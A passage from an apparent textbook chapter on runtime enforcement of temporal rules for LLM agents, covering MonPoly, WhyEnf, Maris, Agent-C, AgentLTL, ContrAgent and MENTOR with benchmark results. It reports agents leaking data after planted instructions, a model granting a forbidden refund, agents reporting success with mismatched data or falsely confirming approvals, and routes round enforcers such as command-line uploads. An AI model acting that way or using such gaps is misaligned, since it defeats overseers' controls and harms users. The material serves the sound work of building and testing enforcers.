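| close(a) | cause it | the account system accepts commands from the enforcer |
| approve(u, f) | only observe it | the decision belongs to a person |

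An enforcer also needs its own clock. MonPoly detects a missed deadline only when the next event arrives, but an enforcer has to close an account in time even if the agent has stopped producing events. Hublet and colleagues therefore let the enforcer send commands without waiting for an event, as well as in response to events.

A rule is enforceable if some enforcer can keep the system compliant at all times. It is transparently enforceable if some enforcer can do so while intervening only when the rule would otherwise be violated. For example, if a rule requires a recent approval for every share, blocking all sharing enforces it, but a transparent enforcer blocks only the shares that lack a recent approval.

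| Rule | What the enforcer does | Enforceable? |
|---|---|---|
| sharing needs an approval from the last 24 hours | suppresses `share` | transparently |
| a stopped copy never acts again | suppresses `act` | transparently |
| at most 50 copies are alive | suppresses `spawn` | transparently |
| the agent closes every account within 30 days | causes `close` just before the deadline | transparently |
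| somebody approves each file within an hour *after* the agent shares it | suppresses every `share` | yes, but not transparently |
| within an hour of a fault, the agent shares an approved report | nothing that always works | no |

In the fifth rule, the enforcer has to allow or block a share before it is clear whether Ana will approve the file. It could allow the sharing of a file she never approves, or block the sharing of one she would have approved ten minutes later. Blocking every share is the only safe choice, but then the agent can't share anything. In the last rule, the enforcer can't prevent the fault or Ana's absence.

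Enforcing the account rule depends on `close` being causable. If the enforcer couldn't cause `close`, it could only stop the agent from opening accounts. Without a deadline, the rule would require only that the agent eventually close every account. There would then be no last moment to act, so an enforcer that closed an account would always be intervening earlier than necessary.

### Deciding enforceability from the formula

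WhyEnf, an enforcement tool for MFOTL, takes a formula and a list of which events it can suppress and which it can cause. It checks whether the formula belongs to a fragment known to be enforceable, and it can enforce every formula that passes.

No program can decide for every MFOTL formula whether it is enforceable. If all the events in a rule are only observable, the enforcer can't intervene, so the rule is enforceable exactly when no trace violates it. A program that could decide this could also decide satisfiability, which is undecidable for MFOTL. A formula that fails WhyEnf's check may therefore still be enforceable.

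The form of the sharing rule shows that it is enforceable. The rule is an implication that the enforcer must keep true for every file and recipient at every time point, either by making the left side false or by making the right side true. The enforcer can't cause the approval that the right side requires, but it can make the left side false by suppressing `share(f, r)`.

For the account rule, the enforcer makes the right side true. It can cause close(a), and it gets the account to close from the earlier event open(a). This reasoning fails if the enforcer can't satisfy the rule through either side, as when a rule requires an approval after an event that the enforcer can't prevent.

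Hublet and colleagues applied WhyEnf to Article 7(1) of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. It requires an organisation that relies on a person's consent to be able to demonstrate that consent. They started from DAPRECO, an existing formalisation of most of the GDPR, and converted 966 of its formulas into MFOTL. The core of the corrected Article 7(1) is

`always ∀d ∀e. ((process(d) and based_on(d, e) and once consent(e)) → can_prove(e))`

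where d is a processing task and e is an act of consent. The original formula had no `once`, so it applied only if the person consented at the very moment of processing. In the normal case, with consent given earlier, the left side would be false and an enforcer would never block anything. Legal experts had reviewed the DAPRECO version of this article without catching the mistake.

With `process` suppressable and the other events observable, the corrected rule passed WhyEnf's check for transparent enforceability. The enforcer blocks processing exactly when the organisation can't demonstrate earlier consent. When a rule fails the check, Hublet and colleagues suggest first giving the enforcer more control, then changing the rule, and only then redefining the events. No lawyers took part in their case study, and WhyEnf can't determine whether a formula matches the law.

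### Asking MonPoly before each action

Maris, the privacy checker whose event translation we met in the previous section, turns MonPoly into an enforcer for groups of agents. For each action that an agent proposes, it does the following:

1. Intercept the message or tool call before it takes effect, and translate it into events.
2. Make a temporary log of all recorded events plus the proposed ones.
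3. Run MonPoly on this log with the option `-negate`.
4. If MonPoly prints nothing, carry out the action and record it.
5. If MonPoly prints a violation, block the action, mask some of its fields or log a warning, as the rule's author has chosen.

Masking is a useful compromise between blocking a message and sending it unchanged. For example, the recipient still gets a message about patients, but with the phone numbers replaced. A warning lets the action through, so it doesn't enforce anything.

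Cui and colleagues tested Maris on three suites of 20 tasks, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini controlling the agents. In some tests, one compromised agent either only read what it received or also planted instructions asking for more.

| Suite | Rule | Violations without Maris | Violations with Maris | Tasks completed with Maris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hospital | only the outreach agent sees patients' details | 80% when reading, 75% when asking | 0% | 100% |
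| hospital | messages need a patient query from the last hour | – | 0% | – |
| supply chain | supplier data needs the supplier's consent | – | 0% | – |
| travel | the hotel agent gets no flight customer's details | 100% in both cases | 0% | 100% |
| travel | analysis needs the customer's consent | – | 0% | – |

The results in the first and fourth rows are good evidence that agents can still work under such restrictions. The other three rules depend on history, and Cui and colleagues tested them by shifting timestamps, withdrawing consent or leaving it out. All those runs were supposed to fail, so the violation rates don't show how often a rule about the past would block legitimate work.

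One of the rules also shows how easily a fixed list can creep back in. For the supply chain, Cui and colleagues wrote a separate formula for each of three suppliers:

`data("supplier1") → (once consent("supplier1") and not once revoke("supplier1"))`

A fourth supplier would have no protection. A supplier who withdraws consent and later renews it would also remain blocked for ever. MFOTL can handle both cases with a single rule:

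`always ∀s. (data(s) → ((not revoke(s)) since consent(s)))`

### The cost of rereading the log

Enforcement took 4.87% of the running time on average. The overhead was 1.1% for the supply chain, 5.0% for the hospital and 9.3% for travel, where a typical run needed 61 checks. In total, Maris added an average of 1.13 seconds per task compared with running the same agents without it, mostly because the agents needed longer prompts to produce structured messages.

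These runs were short, and Maris rereads the whole history each time it checks a rule about the past. The first check reads one event and the second reads two, so n checks read about n²/2 events in total. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, or one every 8.6 seconds. At the 400,000 events per second that MonPoly reached in the replay study, after about 346 days a single check would take longer than the gap between actions. At the 23,000 events per second from the comparison with VeriMon, that would happen after 20 days.

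For the sharing rule, Maris could simply drop events older than 24 hours. A more general solution is to keep one monitor running, but then a blocked action must not remain in its tables. The enforcer could save a copy of the tables before each proposal and restore it after a refusal. Alternatively, we could log the request as an event of its own:

`always ∀f ∀r. (request(f, r) → once[0,24h] ∃u. approve(u, f))`

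The agent's software shares an object only if the request to share it causes no violation. If the software refuses the request, the request still happened, so the software does not have to remove it from the record.

### Calling a solver while the model writes

Agent-C, which Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present, checks a tool call while a language model is still generating it. Its rules use a few predicates about tool calls:

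- `before` requires an earlier call whenever a certain call occurs.
- `after` requires a later call.
- `forall` puts a condition on every call of a tool, for example that `rm` never gets the path `/root`.
- `exists` requires at least one call that meets a condition.

There is also a predicate for two calls in sequence. Without its deadline, the sharing rule could look like this:

`before(share(file = f), True, approve(file = g), f == g)`

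Agent-C translates this into first-order logic, with positions in the trace as numbers:

`∀t. (tool(t) = share → ∃s. (s < t and tool(s) = approve and file(s) = file(t)))`

Suppose the trace contains an approval of f1 at position 0, and the model proposes to share f2 at position 1. Agent-C gives both facts and the rule to Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. The rule requires an approval of f2 before position 1, but the only earlier approval is for f1. Z3 finds the conditions contradictory, and Agent-C discards the call. With an `after` rule, the required call could still come later, so the conditions remain satisfiable and Agent-C allows the proposed call.

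Agent-C therefore checks whether any continuation could still comply, which is the prefix problem we found undecidable in general. Z3 may give up or exceed its two-minute limit. Agent-C blocks the call unless Z3 returns "satisfiable", so a difficult rule can make Agent-C block a permitted call but can't let a forbidden one through.

When Agent-C refuses a call and can access the model's next-word probabilities, it goes back to the start of the tool name and tries a different continuation. With commercial models, it has to discard the whole call and prompt again. In a test with the small model Qwen3-8B, going back within the call used up to 40% fewer input tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) and completed more tasks. If every attempt fails, the agent receives an error message. Agent-C doesn't make missing calls itself, so if an agent stops with an `after` rule unfulfilled, the session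 ends with an error.

### Agent-C on τ-bench

Kamath and colleagues used τ-bench's 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, and added to each group 17 hostile tasks in which the user wants something forbidden. Conformance is the share of runs that break no rule, and utility is the share that also complete the task.

| Model and ordinary tasks | Conformance without Agent-C | Conformance with Agent-C | Utility without Agent-C | Utility with Agent-C |
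|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

Over all tasks, including the hostile ones, conformance rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Kamath and colleagues report that utility rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. If we weight the results in the table by the number of tasks, utility is lower but still rises, from about 66% to 69% for Claude and from about 61% to 64% for GPT-5.

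The hostile retail tasks show the largest difference. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules in 23.5% of them and carried out the harmful request in 29.4%. In one task, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account, and the model tried to comply although its instructions forbade it. Agent-C's rule looks up the original payment method in the shop's database, so the customer's insistence doesn't affect the check.

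Both models are from 2025, and their successors may well break fewer rules without enforcement. Enforcement would then help less, but its guarantee would still be useful. The 100% figure follows from how Agent-C works, and it applies only to the rules that somebody has written down.

### Three enforcers from 2026

Other systems besides Agent-C also combine temporal rules with data values. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses one set of rules to score finished runs, block actions and train models. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, which separates what the agent must do from what its environment must provide. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that blocks forbidden calls and suggests permitted ones.

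AgentLTL handles unlimited argument values with quantifiers that range over values found in the trace, such as the files the agent has opened so far. It replaces a quantified rule with one copy per value and checks each copy.

MENTOR tracks each object separately, much like trace slicing. In its example, an agent must check the distance before booking a trip. A check for Toronto–Chicago doesn't permit a booking for Toronto–Montreal, because each route has its own state. For other arguments, such as the travel class, MENTOR uses Z3, which can also find a permitted value when the agent has chosen a forbidden one.

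ContrAgent first converts each call into answers to a fixed list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether an argument matches a pattern or whether the agent has called this tool more than ten times. The rules are ordinary LTL formulas over these answers, so ContrAgent can compile each rule into a finite automaton. The automaton doesn't need to reread the log, which gives ContrAgent an advantage over Maris on long runs.

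The fixed list makes it harder to link values across steps. ContrAgent can store a value under a named key and later test whether an argument equals it. But if one key holds the most recently approved file, and Ana approves f1 and then f2, the second approval overwrites the first, and ContrAgent would wrongly refuse to share f1. Giving each file its own key would bring back the fixed list of propositions that failed at the start.

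AgentLTL can link steps through its variables, and MENTOR can look up earlier calls and results for the same object. In a hospital task from the benchmark SOP-Bench, for example, an agent had to look up a patient's insurance status and use the result for registration. Anand and colleagues found that in 68% of the runs by the model Qwen3 that the benchmark counted as successful, the agent had registered patients with data that didn't match the lookups. The benchmark never compared the values. With MENTOR, no successful run had this error.

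| Tool | Unlimited values | Links across steps | What it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLTL | quantifiers over values in the trace | yes | a score from 0 to 1 and the result for each rule |
| MENTOR | separate state for each object, with Z3 for arguments | yes | the violated rule, a suggested call and any open duties |
| ContrAgent | fixed yes-or-no tests | only through stored keys and counters | whether the agent or its environment failed, or neither has yet |

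ContrAgent's report is useful for assigning responsibility. For example, an agent may have to keep refunds within an authorised limit, on the assumption that another service supplies the correct limit. If that service fails, Xiao and colleagues count it as a failure of the environment. A rule that requires an action stays open while the action is outstanding, and fails only if the session ends without it.

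MENTOR goes further by treating the run as a game between the agent and its environment. Before any run starts, it computes which calls would make compliance impossible whatever the environment does next, and which would bring the agent closer to finishing. This is a form of reactive synthesis, the strategy-finding problem we met when checking rules for consistency. It is practical here because each object's rule has a small finite graph.

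None of the three has time intervals in its rule language, and neither does Agent-C, so a 24-hour limit would need a separate check of the approval's age. Maris can express such limits directly in MFOTL.

### Actions that never reach the enforcer

Suppression works only for actions that wait for the enforcer's permission. If the agent can also upload files from a command line, blocking the sending tool doesn't prevent those uploads. The agent might also paste the contents of f2 into a chat message. MENTOR checks only tool calls, and Anand and colleagues say it can't ensure that the agent's written answers are correct.

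The data a rule depends on can also change between the check and the action. Agent-C assumes that no other process alters this data. If a user withdraws an approval after Agent-C has looked it up but before the agent sends the file, the agent still shares the file, which the rule forbids. To prevent this, the sending tool would have to check the approval and send the file in one indivisible step.

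### Wrong labels produce wrong refusals

An enforcer acts on its record of events, so mistakes in that record directly affect which actions it blocks. MENTOR uses a language model to turn free text, such as a tool's answer, into labels for its rules. On one group of tasks, Qwen3, acting as the agent under MENTOR, completed 80% of tasks in all three runs when OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did the labelling. With several smaller models as labellers, the figure was 2% to 7%, far worse than with no enforcement. A small model that Anand and colleagues had trained for labelling reached 68%.

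Approvals remain a weak point in Agent-C because the agent itself reports them. Kamath and colleagues gave the agent a tool called `action_confirmed`, which Agent-C uses to check whether the user has confirmed an action. An agent that misreads a reply, or is trying to finish its task, can call this tool when the user hasn't said yes. Having the user's interface record the confirmation would be safer.

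### Refused steps and unfinished tasks

Blocking an action keeps the agent within the rules but doesn't complete its task. In one test by Anand and colleagues, a user asked for a business-class flight that company policy didn't allow, so the agent should have booked economy. AgentSpec, an older rule-based tool, blocked the business booking in 13 of 20 runs without suggesting an alternative, and five runs ended with no flight. In another test, a language model acting as the judge wrongly blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless lookups.

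MENTOR's suggestions reduce this problem. In its tests, a task counted as passed only if the agent got it right in all five runs. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, the pass rate rose from 34% to 61% on airline tasks and from 21% to 40% on retail tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5's pass rate on retail tasks rose only from 23% to 26%. MENTOR also blocks the agent from finishing while a required action is outstanding, but in these tests it gave up after 25 calls, so it can't guarantee that the agent takes the action.

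Elkoussy and Perez compared two responses to a violation. In the milder one, AgentLTL blocks the call with a warning but lets it through if the agent immediately repeats it unchanged. This isn't strictly enforcement, because the agent can override the block, but it improved the average compliance score of five of seven models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved most, from 0.60 to 0.87. The stricter response ends the run after three violations of the same rule, and three of the models scored lowest under it. The tasks used artificial arithmetic tools, so the effects may differ in size on real work.

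Elkoussy and Perez point out that stopping an agent halfway through a task can also do damage. Suppose the agent is replacing a client's outdated report. It deletes the old file, and the enforcer then refuses to let it share the new one because the approval has expired. Each decision was correct, but the client now has no report. To prevent this, before allowing the deletion, the enforcer would have to check that the approval will still be valid when the agent shares the new file.
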